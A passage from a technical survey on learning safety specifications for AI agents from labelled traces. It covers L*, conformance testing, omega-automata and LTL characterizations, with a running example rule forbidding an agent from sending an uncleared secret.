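For the read, send and clear rule, the first table contains ε, r, s and c, all permitted. The learner therefore conjectures a single state that permits everything. Suppose the counterexample is r s. Replacing r with ε leaves s, which is permitted, so s becomes a column. (In the original version, the rows ε and r look equal, but s is permitted and r s is not. This inconsistency produces the same column.)

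| Row | Label | Label with s added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | permitted | permitted | state "clean" |
| r | permitted | forbidden | new state "holding" |
| s | permitted | permitted | same as ε |
| c | permitted | permitted | same as ε |
| r r | permitted | forbidden | same as r |
| r s | forbidden | forbidden | new state "violated" |
| r c | permitted | permitted | same as ε |
| r s r, r s s, r s c | forbidden | forbidden | same as r s |

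The table is closed again, and the second conjecture is the correct three-state automaton.

The table holds labels for 17 different traces. Six extend r s, so a learner that has been told the rule is a safety property can fill in those labels itself. The other eleven, which include r r s, are exactly the traces in the characteristic sample that the general recipe gave for RPNI. A teacher needed the finished automaton to compile that sample, whereas L* obtains it from one counterexample.

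For a rule with n states and k actions, each wrong conjecture leads to at least one new state, so L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The table has at most n + kn rows and n columns, so filling it takes on the order of kn² membership queries. Each counterexample adds at most one query per action it contains. With 50 states and 20 actions, the table has up to 52,500 entries, which would take about 22 weeks of full-time work to label at a minute each. Learning the same class from random traces took about 395,000 labels.

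### Asking whether the rule is correct

To answer an equivalence query, the reviewer must compare a whole automaton with an unwritten intention. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) accepts that expecting a domain expert to answer such queries correctly may be unreasonable.

Membership queries alone are not enough. With 20 possible actions, there are 25.6 billion eight-action traces. If the rule forbids only one of them and its continuations, each answer of "permitted" eliminates at most one candidate. An equivalence query proposing that everything is permitted would expose the forbidden trace immediately.

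Angluin's substitute is random testing. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

random traces and has them labelled. Any disagreement with the conjecture is a counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops. A conjecture with error of at least ε passes with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ, so the result is a PAC guarantee. With 50 states, 20 actions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, testing adds at most about 103,000 labels to the 52,500 in the table. This is still well below 395,000, and the computation is fast.

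Like any PAC guarantee, this one is weak when violations are rare. For the read, send and clear rule, L*'s first conjecture permits every trace. With the same ε and δ, L* tests that conjecture on only 369 traces. If one trace in 10,000 is a violation, there is a 96% chance that the sample contains none and L* accepts the conjecture. An operator who knows of even one violation should therefore give it to the learner at the start.

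Conformance testing comes from hardware and software testing, where engineers check a machine they can't look inside against a known design. It can give an exact answer, but only with a bound on the machine's number of states. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that without this bound, some machine that differs from the design will pass whatever finite set of tests is chosen, just as some Pₖ fits any finite sample.

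The classic technique is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits to Chow and Vasilevskii. Suppose the true automaton has at most e more states than the conjecture. Each test is a trace that leads to one of the conjecture's states, then any e + 1 actions, then a suffix that distinguishes states. The middle actions are needed because a hidden state can be up to e steps from the known ones, and one more action tests where it leads. If the reviewer's labels match the conjecture on every test, the conjecture is correct.

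Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests as O(n²k^(e+1)). Ignoring the constant factor, this comes to:

| Extra states allowed for | 3 states, 3 actions | 50 states, 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 million |
| 2 | 243 | 20 million |
| 5 | 6,561 | 160 billion |

Newer methods often need fewer tests in practice, but Larrauri and Bloem explain that none improves on the W-method in the worst case. A human reviewer could check the small rule, allowing for a few extra states, but not the large one. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes a common compromise, running a random selection of the tests. If the state bound holds and the conjecture is wrong, the full set of tests contains a counterexample, so it is better to sample from that set than from all possible traces.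 The sample can still miss the counterexample.

### Where membership queries do not help

L* doesn't break RSA, even though an efficient learner from random traces would. An attacker running L* would have to answer its membership queries, which means decrypting messages. However, some encryption systems stay secure even if the attacker can have any messages decrypted before seeing the one to attack. *When won't membership queries help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1995) uses such systems to show that several classes, including nondeterministic automata, context-free grammars and intersections of DFAs, remain hard to learn even with membership queries. The proofs assume that breaking RSA, factoring Blum integers or recognising squares mod N is hard.

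Intersections of DFAs matter most here because a policy made of several rules that must all hold is an intersection. They are harder to learn than single DFAs because of the encoding, in which a trace repeats its contents many times. A learner may ask about a malformed trace, whose copies differ, and the attacker has to answer without knowing the key. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that several small DFAs can together check that all the copies match, but one small DFA can't. The policy can therefore forbid every malformed trace, so the attacker can answer that the trace is forbidden.

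L* can still learn such a policy as a single DFA, but that DFA can be very large. Suppose there are 20 secrets, each with its own read and clear actions, and the policy forbids sending while the agent holds any of them. The DFA has to track which secrets the agent holds, so it needs 2²⁰ + 1, or 1,048,577, states. If the reviewer instead says, for each secret separately, whether the trace leaks it, the learner only has to find 20 three-state DFAs.

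### Questions that separate rival formulas

A learner that can list every rule in its class does not need equivalence queries. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes such a learner for LTL on finite traces. The learner lists all formulas up to a given size that fit the labels so far and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. It picks a rival from the list and searches for a trace on which the two disagree. The reviewer labels that trace, which eliminates at least one of them. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the reviewer. Once no rivals are left, the hypothesis is equivalent to the true rule, provided the true rule was on the list.

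Roy and Huang tested this on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them the learner could propose any trace, and for the other 16, only traces possible in one of four simulated environments, such as an office or a taxi service. The learner identified every target in every run when it compared all rivals. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could propose any trace and 12.5 in the environments, including about ten for random traces at the start.

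The guaranteed bound on the number of questions is far weaker. It is one less than the number of different rules in the class. The largest searches covered up to 5.1 million formulas, many of them equivalent. If every answer halved the list of remaining formulas, 23 questions would be enough. The learner averaged 20.9 questions for the largest targets.

Comparing only three rivals before stopping was much less reliable. Depending on the order of the rivals, the learner succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 free runs and 40 to 64 of 80 environment runs. The wrong formulas from the failed runs also served as a test of random checking. Sixty random tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas with free traces but only 3 of 135 in the environments, where 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected formulas were wrong on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, so the PAC guarantee held even though they were not the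 right rules.

The reviewer can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect hints did not harm the full comparison if the learner used them only to decide which rivals to compare first. When it used them to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

The results are impressive, but the reviewer was a program that knew the target and never made a mistake. The learner also knew the size of the target to within one symbol. The targets had at most seven symbols, and extending one search to nine produced 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory. With a waiting action, the read, send and clear rule can naturally be written as "always, if r, then either never s or no s until c", which already takes nine symbols in the paper's notation.

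### Learning a safe system without the rule

An operator may care less about the rule than about having a system that obeys it. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues (2020) learn such a system directly in *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification*. The system is a finite-state machine that responds to every possible input. All of its behaviour must be permitted, but it needn't exhibit every permitted behaviour.

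The learner asks two kinds of question. In the first, it describes a history of inputs, with a set of possible responses at each step, and asks which responses are permitted next, no matter which of the earlier ones occurred. In the second, it asks whether everything a proposed machine might do is permitted. If not, the counterexample is always a forbidden behaviour that the machine could produce.

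Combining the behaviours of two safe systems can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a system must grant each request immediately or at the next step, but must never make two grants in a row. A system that sometimes grants immediately and sometimes waits one step can break this rule, because a delayed grant may be followed directly by an immediate one. The learner therefore keeps separate tables for incompatible choices like these. The number of questions is polynomial in the size of the rule, the length of the counterexamples and the number of mutually incompatible systems.

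In experiments, Bloem and colleagues learned systems with up to 268 states. The largest required about 2 million ordinary membership queries, 17,083 questions about sets of responses and only seven about a whole machine. A program took over four and a half hours to answer them all from a written specification. A human reviewer couldn't answer nearly that many. Bloem and colleagues note that random membership queries could replace the questions about whole machines, but the guarantee would then be only that the learned machine is probably approximately correct (PAC). Any remaining error would be a violation of the specification, because a machine that merely omits permitted behaviour counts as correct.

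### What it costs to ask about an agent's actions

When engineers learn a model of existing software, they answer a membership query by running the software. For a safety rule, the reviewer can usually judge a written trace instead. If the label depends on what an action would do, such as whether an upload would reach an outside server, someone may have to run the trace in a sandbox.

The written trace also has to be realistic. In Angluin's example, a learner would need to simulate X-rays of possible tumours before asking a doctor about them. Similarly, the trace r r s is only three letters, but the reviewer may need to know which files the agent read, what they contained and who received the message. The learner has to invent these details, and some may affect the label.

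A single wrong answer can do as much damage as it does with RPNI. If r r s is marked as permitted, the learner again produces an automaton that allows a leak after two reads. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin et al., 1997) shows that DFAs remain learnable in polynomial time when some membership answers are missing or wrong, but the method still uses equivalence queries.

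Reviewers may also be unsure of their labels. *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* (Wu, 2020) gives each label a degree of confidence, and the learner tries to match the confident ones. The only guarantee for the fast algorithm allows its error to be exponentially larger than that of the best small automaton.

L* tries every action after every state, so it may ask about traces that could never occur, such as one where the agent closes a file it never opened. The reviewer might have no opinion on such a trace. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) studies learning when several languages fit the answers and any of them is acceptable. Marking all impossible traces as forbidden is simpler, but then the learner has to learn how the environment works as well as the safety rule, which can require an automaton with many more states.

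The learner can instead ask only about traces that can occur in its environment, as Roy and Huang's learner does. Larrauri and Bloem adapt conformance testing to the same restriction. This avoids pointless questions, but the learned rule is reliable only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the agent's software currently blocks two reads in a row. If the only actions are r, s and c, no possible trace distinguishes the correct rule from the faulty one that allows sending after a second read. If an update removes the block, r r s becomes possible, and the faulty rule permits it.

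## Rules about unending behaviour

Every trace in the earlier sections ended, but some systems run indefinitely, such as an agent that watches a network for intrusions. The usual model of such a run is an ω-word, an infinite sequence of actions, of which an observer sees only a finite beginning. A learner given labels only for these beginnings can identify all regular safety properties, but no larger class of regular rules that includes them.

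### Violations that never show

Consider two rules for this agent:

- never send an uncleared secret
- answer every alarm eventually

The first rule is a safety property, but the second is not. Only an infinite run can break the second rule, because an agent that has left an alarm unanswered for a million steps could still answer it at the next step.

Alpern and Schneider formally defined such rules, along with safety. A set P of infinite runs is a liveness property if every finite trace u has a continuation β with uβ ∈ P, so no finite trace makes it impossible to satisfy P. They also proved that every rule about infinite runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. An operator who wants both of the rules above has a rule that combines the two kinds.

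### What a label on an unfinished run means

"Permitted" is ambiguous when a run hasn't finished. De la Higuera and Janodet (2001), in *Inference of Omega-Languages from Prefixes*, distinguish two meanings. A beginning may count as permitted if at least one of its infinite continuations obeys the rule, or only if all of them do. The same choice arises for forbidden beginnings. For the two rules above, these beginnings get each label:

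| Meaning of the label | Never send an uncleared secret | Answer every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted: some continuation obeys the rule | those without a violation | all |
| Permitted: every continuation obeys the rule | none | none |
| Forbidden: some continuation breaks the rule | all | all |
| Forbidden: every continuation breaks the rule | those with a violation | none |

The first and last rows are close to what a reviewer would naturally mean by "fine so far" and "already broken". With these meanings, every beginning of a run has exactly one label. The labels also determine a safety property completely, because an infinite run obeys the property exactly when all its beginnings are "fine so far".

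This turns the problem back into one about finite traces. De la Higuera and Janodet give a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies all safe ω-languages, the regular safety properties of infinite runs, from such labels. In *Constructing Deterministic Parity Automata from Positive and Negative Examples*, Bohn and Löding (2024) describe the algorithm as an adaptation of state merging, which RPNI uses on finite traces.

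The two middle rows suit the opposite kind of rule, such as "run a self-test at some point". A finite beginning of a trace can permanently fulfil such a rule but can't break it. Swapping the labels "permitted" and "forbidden" turns the rule into a safety property.

For the alarm rule, every row of the table contains "all" or "none", so the labels carry very little information. The stricter rule "answer every alarm, and file infinitely many reports" has the same entries, so no label of any of the four kinds, on any beginning, distinguishes the two rules.

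This pair of rules is enough to prove de la Higuera and Janodet's result that no learner can identify all the regular ω-languages from labelled beginnings, whichever meanings the labels have. These are the languages that Büchi automata recognise. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. The result also holds for the smaller class that deterministic Büchi automata recognise, which contains both alarm rules.

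### Why safety properties are the limit

De la Higuera and Janodet also proved that if a class contains all the safe ω-languages and even one other regular ω-language, no learner can identify the class in the limit from "fine so far" and "already broken" labels, however long the learner runs.

1. Let L be a regular rule that is not a safety property. Let L′ be the set of infinite runs whose every beginning has some continuation in L.
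2. L′ is a safety property. If a run is outside L′, one of its beginnings has no continuation in L, and then it has none in L′ either. L′ is also regular, so it belongs to the class.
3. L′ contains every run in L. The two rules must differ, because L′ is a safety property and L is not.
4. A beginning has a continuation in L′ exactly when it has one in L, so both rules give every beginning the same label.
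5. A learner therefore receives the same data for both rules, even if it eventually sees every label. It can't settle on L in one case and on L′ in the other.

When L is the alarm rule, L′ permits everything. A learner that assumes a safety property will receive only permitted beginnings and return a rule that fits all the data but forbids nothing. If the operator wants both original rules, the learner recovers only the one about secrets.

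The theorem doesn't exclude every class that contains a liveness property. If an operator already knows that the rule is one of the two at the start of this section, a single "already broken" label is enough to identify it. But with these labels, a learnable class can contain at most one liveness property, since every liveness property gives all beginnings the label "fine so far".

Adding a deadline to the rule often avoids the problem. "Answer every alarm within 100 steps" is a safety property, and if one answer deals with all outstanding alarms, a DFA with 102 states can check it. The learner can then use ordinary labelled traces, provided they show where the deadline lies. A monitor can also report a missed deadline, whereas it could never report a violation of the original rule.

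### Examples that end in a loop

If the operator really means "eventually", the learner needs infinitely long examples that can be written in finite form. Researchers use ultimately periodic words, written u(v)^ω, in which the system carries out the actions u once and then repeats v forever. For example, alarm (wait)^ω breaks the alarm rule and (alarm answer)^ω obeys it. The length of an example is defined as the length of u plus the length of v.

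Restricting examples to ultimately periodic words loses nothing in principle, because two regular ω-languages that agree on all such words are equal. This follows from work by the logician J. Richard Büchi in the 1960s. Such examples also help to single out some kinds of LTL formula, according to *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026).

Every log is finite, so someone has to supply any infinite example. If an engineer has a finite-state model of the system, they can find real loops by checking when the system returns to an earlier state. An AI agent whose record of past actions keeps growing may never return to exactly the same state. If it doesn't, a reviewer has to judge a hypothetical loop.

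With such examples, the alarm rule becomes easy to learn. A deterministic Büchi automaton with two states can check it:

| State | on alarm | on answer | on wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle (start, accepting) | pending | idle | idle |
| pending | pending | idle | pending |

A run passes through "idle" infinitely often exactly when no alarm stays unanswered for ever. Five examples determine this automaton for a suitable learner:

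- permitted: (wait)^ω, answer (wait)^ω and alarm answer (wait)^ω
- forbidden: alarm (wait)^ω and alarm alarm (wait)^ω

The continuation (wait)^ω serves as a distinguishing suffix because it is permitted from "idle" and forbidden from "pending". The five labels therefore show which state each transition leads to. They also show that "idle" is accepting, since the permitted examples end up looping there, and that "pending" is not, since the forbidden ones end up looping there.

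### Equivalent beginnings that need different states

The alarm rule is a favourable case. DFA learners rely on the fact that two beginnings can share a state if no continuation separates them. This fails for some rules about infinite runs, and Angluin and Fisman illustrate the failure with the language

(a+b)*(bba)^ω.

The rule allows every run that starts with any finite sequence of a's and b's and then repeats b b a forever. If b is a check and a is a report, the agent must eventually settle into a routine of two checks followed by a report.

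How a run starts doesn't affect whether it obeys this rule, so all beginnings have the same permitted continuations. A Büchi automaton for the rule needs more than one state, even though the identical continuations suggest that one would be enough. With only one state, every run passes through the same state, so the automaton accepts either all runs or none.

A machine with three states can count the checks since the last report, up to two. It records a mistake when a report comes after fewer than two checks, or when a third check comes in a row. A run is permitted if it contains only finitely many mistakes. The machine needs the three states only to recognise the loop. All three permit the same continuations, so a learner that separates states only when a continuation is labelled differently would never find them.

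A second difficulty with infinite runs is that the learner has no obvious single automaton to aim for. Every regular language of finite traces has a unique smallest DFA, which a computer can find efficiently from any other DFA for the language. Casares, Löding and Walukiewicz explain in *Layered automata* (2026) that a language of infinite runs may have several different smallest deterministic automata. Finding one is NP-hard for every standard type of deterministic automaton that can recognise all regular ω-languages, even if an automaton for the language is already available.

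### How large the samples must be

Nondeterministic ω-automata have no characteristic samples of polynomial size. Angluin and Fisman cite a proof that uses a family of rules whose automata grow quadratically but whose characteristic samples must each contain an example of at least exponential length.

A simpler rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the only actions are wait and send, and the rule forbids the first send if the number of waits before it is a positive multiple of every prime up to 19. A nondeterministic automaton can check this with 79 states by guessing a prime that doesn't divide the number of waits and counting the waits modulo that prime. The smallest forbidden number of waits is the product of the eight primes, 9,699,690, so any example that separates this rule from one that permits everything must contain more than 9,699,690 actions.

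As with finite traces, the characteristic sample of one of these two rules must contain such an example. The sample for "everything is permitted" stays the same as the list of primes grows, so the samples for the other rules must contain the long examples. The obstacle is how compactly a nondeterministic automaton can describe a rule, not liveness, since the rule paired with "everything is permitted" here is a safety property. A deterministic automaton for that rule would need millions of states, and the example is not long relative to that size.

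Angluin and Fisman call a rule fully informative if some deterministic automaton for it has only one state for each group of equivalent beginnings. They prove that, for these rules, one polynomial-time algorithm can compute a characteristic sample from an automaton and another can learn the rule from that sample. As in the alarm example, part of the sample determines the transitions and the rest determines which loops are permitted. The result covers all six common ways of defining acceptance for infinite runs.

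The fully informative classes include the alarm rule and every regular safety property. They also contain languages at every level of the Wagner hierarchy, which ranks regular ω-languages by how complicated their acceptance conditions must be. Angluin and Fisman mention a small experiment in which the vast majority of randomly generated automata of one general type belonged to these classes. The routine of two checks and a report is outside them, because all its beginnings are equivalent but an automaton needs more than one state to recognize it.

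Bohn and Löding's 2021 extension of RPNI also learns every fully informative rule of several common types from polynomial data. It reuses a state if some acceptance condition could still fit the examples. This lets it learn some rules outside the fully informative classes, but there are regular ω-languages that it can never learn.

### A learner that reaches every regular rule

Bohn and Löding's 2024 algorithm closes that gap. It was the first polynomial-time learner for deterministic ω-automata to identify every regular ω-language in the limit from labelled examples. It produces a deterministic parity automaton, a type that can recognise every regular ω-language. A parity automaton assigns numbers called priorities to its transitions and accepts a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

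The algorithm has three main steps.

1. It groups beginnings that seem equivalent. Within each group, it also compares pieces of loops, and separates two pieces if completing them in the same way gives loops with different labels.
2. It uses these groups to assign a priority to each beginning of the example runs.
3. It runs a standard query-learning algorithm to find a machine that produces these priorities, and answers the queries itself from the results of step 2.

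Comparing loops provides information that continuations can't. In the routine of two checks and a report, a and b are equivalent as beginnings but not as pieces of a loop. Adding "b a" after each and repeating the result forever gives (aba)^ω, which is forbidden, and (bba)^ω, which is permitted.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the sample, but the sample may have to be very large. Bohn and Löding prove an upper bound on its size that is exponential in the number of states of the smallest deterministic parity automaton for the rule. They don't show that so much data is always necessary. If k is fixed in advance, the bound is polynomial for rules that need at most k states for each group of equivalent beginnings.

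That condition helps little with rules about how a system eventually behaves. Löding and Walukiewicz (2025), in *Minimal History-Deterministic Co-Büchi Automata*, point out that if a rule does not depend on any finite beginning, there is only one group, so a fixed k leaves only finitely many such rules for a given set of actions.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Löding and Walukiewicz give a learner for co-Büchi languages that needs polynomial time and polynomial data. A co-Büchi language permits a run if its automaton can read the run with only finitely many mistakes, so the routine of two checks and a report is an example. This was the first efficient learner for a class of ω-automata that can express infinitely many rules that don't depend on any finite beginning of a run.

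A co-Büchi language may have no unique smallest deterministic automaton, but it does have a standard smallest history-deterministic automaton. Such an automaton may have several possible next states, but some strategy always chooses well among them using only the actions so far. It can also be exponentially smaller than any deterministic automaton for the same language.

Learning it is still harder than learning a DFA. Löding and Walukiewicz describe its states as groups of pairs of finite words, but only some of the groups become states. There may be exponentially many others, and some of those contain no pair of reasonable length. The learner therefore has to search directly for the groups that become states, which always contain a short pair, instead of listing all the groups and discarding the rest.

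A different representation, a family of DFAs, makes it possible to learn all regular ω-languages from polynomial data. *Saturation Problems for Families of Automata* (Bohn, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this representation. To classify u(v)^ω, a leading automaton reads u, and the state it reaches determines which second DFA reads v. Both u and v are finite, so the methods for learning DFAs apply.

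The difficulty is that one infinite run has many descriptions. For example, (ab)^ω, a(ba)^ω and (abab)^ω are the same run, but a learned family might permit one description and forbid another. Bohn and colleagues found a polynomial-time test for such contradictions, answering a question that had been open for more than three decades. It checks two changes:

- moving the first action of the loop into the part before it, which turns u(ax)^ω into ua(xa)^ω
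- repeating the loop, which turns u(x)^ω into u(xx)^ω, u(xxx)^ω and so on

Combining these changes, forwards and backwards, can turn any description of a run into any other description of the same run, so a family that passes both checks contains no contradictions. The order of the checks matters because the second is computationally hard on its own but takes only polynomial time once the family has passed the first.

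With this test, Bohn and colleagues obtained the first polynomial learners for representations of all regular ω-languages. One learns from a given sample, while the other requests labels, as L* does. The second learner uses the test to find contradictions in its conjecture before submitting it to the reviewer, who therefore never has to judge a family that contradicts itself.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the family. For the routine of two checks and a report, the leading automaton has one state and the second DFA has 12, while the machine that counts checks has three. For other rules, the family can be exponentially larger or exponentially smaller than the smallest parity automaton, so the result doesn't give a polynomial bound on data for parity automata.

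Layered automata, which Casares and colleagues introduced in January 2026, may help close this gap. Every regular ω-language has a unique smallest layered automaton that meets a consistency condition, and it is never larger than the smallest deterministic parity automaton. A computer can find this layered automaton in polynomial time from any deterministic parity automaton for the language. It can also be described in terms of equivalent finite words, which DFA learners use. Casares and colleagues leave the learning algorithm to future work and propose extending the one for co-Büchi languages.

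## Rules written in linear temporal logic

A rule that people are meant to read and edit is often better written as a formula than as an automaton, and LTL is the standard notation. Every LTL formula describes a regular set of finite traces, so the earlier results about DFAs still apply. For most of LTL, however, no finite set of labelled finite traces can uniquely characterize a formula, meaning that it fits that formula and no other.

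### The read, send and clear rule as a formula

LTL formulas combine basic statements, such as "this action is a send", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators. A formula describes the trace from a given step onwards, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step.

| Formula | Read as | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next φ | there is a next step and φ holds there |
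| Fφ | eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| Gφ | always φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |

The read, send and clear rule becomes

G(r → (G¬s ∨ (¬s U c))).

After every read (r), no send (s) comes before the next clear (c), and if no clear follows, no send ever does. If these are the only three actions, this rule is equivalent to the shorter formula G¬(r ∧ Xs), which means that a send never comes directly after a read.

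LTL can't express some regular rules. One is the toggle rule from the discussion of RPNI, where every second read in a row closes access to the secret again. LTL can't check whether the number of consecutive reads is odd or even. A learner restricted to LTL therefore can't return the faulty automaton that RPNI produced when r r s was missing, though it may make other mistakes.

### Six families of formulas

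ten Cate and colleagues worked out which parts of LTL allow unique characterizations. They considered every family of formulas that uses some chosen set of operators, including at least one temporal operator, with at least two basic statements. Besides the operators above, they used "later", which is "eventually" without the current step. On finite traces, every formula in a family has a unique characterization exactly when the family's operators all belong to one of these six sets:

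| Operators | Example | Why finitely many traces are enough |
|---|---|---|
| later, next, and, true | p now and q later | one permitted trace limits the nesting |
| eventually, or, true, false | eventually p or q | there are only finitely many different rules |
| eventually, not, true, false | never p | there are only finitely many different rules |
| eventually, later, next, true | p at the fourth step or after | one permitted trace limits the nesting |
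| next, not | no p at the fourth step | traces of different lengths reveal the nesting |
| later, not | no p after the first step | traces of different lengths reveal the nesting |

In the first family, one trace can limit the nesting. Suppose a trace has n + 1 steps and every basic statement holds at every step. It satisfies a formula in this family exactly when the formula nests at most n temporal operators. Marking the trace as permitted therefore eliminates all formulas with deeper nesting. Only finitely many different rules remain, and one more trace for each wrong rule is enough to eliminate them.

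The third family contains a genuine safety rule, "never p". Let "–" be a step at which no basic statement holds. Three traces single out "never p" within this family:

- permitted: –
- forbidden: – p and p –

But the family is very weak. It can't express "never p and never q", let alone a rule about the order of actions.

According to ten Cate and colleagues, a family with unique characterizations cannot contain "until", and it cannot contain both "and" and "or". Both formulas for the read, send and clear rule are outside all six families. The shorter one uses "always", "next", "and" and "not". These operators are also enough to express every dangerous rival Pₖ, the rule that enforces nothing after k actions.

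### Why finite traces cannot settle "never"

Suppose the class contains "never p" and, for each n, the rule Nₙ that forbids p only during the first n steps:

Nₙ = ¬p ∧ ¬Xp ∧ … ∧ ¬Xⁿ⁻¹p.

The argument about Pₖ applies here too. If no trace in the sample has more than n steps, Nₙ and "never p" agree on the label of every trace in it. But Nₙ permits n steps without p followed by a step with p, which "never p" forbids.

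Infinite traces don't help either. If an infinite trace violates "never p", p first occurs at some step i, so the trace also violates every Nₙ with n ≥ i.

Other rival rules are too strict. Suppose p and q mean that two processes are writing to the same file, and the true rule is that they never write at the same step. For each n, there is a rival that also forbids the processes from taking turns more than n times. The learner can exclude that rival only with a permitted trace in which they take turns more than n times. No finite sample therefore excludes all of these rivals, and each would eventually stop the processes from doing legitimate work. This is a version, with the labels swapped, of an example that ten Cate and colleagues take from earlier work by Fortin and colleagues.

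### Examples that stand for infinitely many traces

One remedy is to allow examples that continue after infinitely many steps. Such a transfinite word might have infinitely many steps without p, then a step with p. It violates "never p" but satisfies every Nₙ, so labelling this one word forbidden rules out every Nₙ. No system can produce such a run, so it is useful mainly as a mathematical tool.

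With transfinite words, ten Cate and colleagues obtain unique characterizations for all formulas built from "later", "and" and "or". They also obtain them for the corresponding formulas with "at every later step" in place of "later", which are closer to safety rules. Adding "not" to the first of these classes destroys the result, and so does adding "next". For the second case, compare these rules:

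- p and q hold together at some step
- either that happens, or p holds for exactly the first n steps considered and q holds at the step after them

A trace can begin with exactly n steps of p for only one value of n, so each example, however long, eliminates at most one rival rule.

The more practical remedy is a schematic example, a pattern that represents many finite traces. Each step in the pattern is a condition, and a star means "repeated any number of times, including zero". A pattern can't contain "or" between sequences, or a star inside a star. Marking a pattern as permitted or forbidden applies that label to every matching trace.

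Two patterns settle "never p":

- permitted: (no p)*
- forbidden: (anything)* p (anything)*

Every finite trace matches exactly one of the patterns, so no other rule fits, whatever the hypothesis class. However, a reviewer who confirms these patterns has practically stated the rule. Patterns are useful when people find it easier to judge them one at a time than to write the whole formula.

For the read, send and clear rule, one pattern covers every violation:

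(anything)* r (no c)* s (anything)*.

The permitted traces are harder to cover. An agent may hold a secret for any number of steps, any number of times, and describing this seems to need nested stars. Ten Cate and colleagues believe that full LTL has no finite characterizations by schematic examples, but they do not prove it. For this rule, a counting argument shows that no such characterization exists.

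With three actions, there are 3 permitted traces of length one, 8 of length two and 21 of length three, and the number grows by a factor of about 2.618 per step. In the repeated block of a permitted pattern, if one step allows r, the next can't allow s. This also applies from the last step to the first, because the block repeats. Each step therefore allows at most two actions on average, so the number of traces of length n that match a pattern grows only about as fast as 2ⁿ. Any finite set of patterns therefore misses some permitted trace, and a rival formula that also forbids that one trace fits all the labels.

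Schematic examples can characterize every formula built from "later", "and" and "or", but the number needed may be very large. For a formula with m symbols, *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* gives a construction with up to 2^(O(m)) permitted examples and 2^(O(m·2^m)) forbidden ones, which is doubly exponential. These are upper bounds, and some formulas need far fewer examples. For instance, three are enough for "p and q together, then r, then p and q together again", where consecutive events may share a step. But Fortin and colleagues proved that ordinary finite traces can't always give characterizations of polynomial size, even for formulas with only "later" and "and".

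### Every formula has a characteristic sample

Characteristic samples are much easier to obtain because they only have to work for one learner. Gold's method of learning by enumeration provides them for all of LTL on finite traces, as ten Cate and colleagues point out.

Suppose the list runs from the shortest formulas to the longest. "Never p", written G¬p, has three symbols, so only finitely many formulas come before it or tie with it. A single trace is enough to eliminate each wrong one. For example, marking the trace – p as forbidden eliminates N₁, which is ¬p. The rivals from N₂ onwards need more than three symbols, so the learner never reaches them. Infinitely many of these rivals still fit the sample, and a learner that ranks formulas differently could return one.

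Enumeration may need exponentially many traces. An older result by Barzdin and Freivalds reduces the number to a polynomial but does not limit their length.

Another approach is to translate the formula into a DFA and use the DFA's characteristic sample. Ten Cate and colleagues do this for infinite runs that end in a loop, written as finite traces with a marker before the loop. A formula with n symbols may become an automaton with 2^(O(n)) states, and making that automaton deterministic can increase the number of states exponentially again. The sample is polynomial in the size of the resulting DFA, so it is at most doubly exponential in n.

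This approach can't give a much better bound in general. Ten Cate and colleagues describe formulas whose length grows in proportion to n but whose DFAs need at least 2^(2^n) states, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Other deterministic automata for infinite runs have the same problem. It is unknown whether a method that works directly with formulas could produce much smaller samples.

### Limiting the length of the formula

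Unique characterizations become possible again if the class contains only formulas up to a fixed length, because the class is then finite.

The most compact obvious way to write Nₙ, a rival of "never p", is ¬(p ∨ X(p ∨ …)), which takes 3n − 1 symbols. Written this way, only N₁, N₂ and N₃ fit within a limit of nine symbols, and the single forbidden trace – – – p eliminates all three.

The number of possible formulas still grows quickly with their length. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives an upper bound of (4a + 20)ᵏ formulas with up to k symbols, where a is the number of different actions. This bound covers formulas that use "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or". Counting "until", "not" and "implies" in the same way raises it to (4a + 32)ᵏ.

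The formula for the read, send and clear rule has 11 symbols, counting repeated parts each time they appear. With a fourth action for waiting, the bound is 48¹¹, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ formulas, which is far too many to eliminate one by one. By the PAC bound, about 4,600 random traces are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, but they may not be enough to catch rare violations.

As with any restriction of the hypothesis class, the limit has to leave room for the true rule.

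### The cost of finding a short formula

Finding a formula that fits a consistent sample is easy, because a long formula can separate each permitted trace from each forbidden one. Such a formula mostly restates the sample, so learners usually look for the shortest formula that fits. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard for many fragments of LTL.

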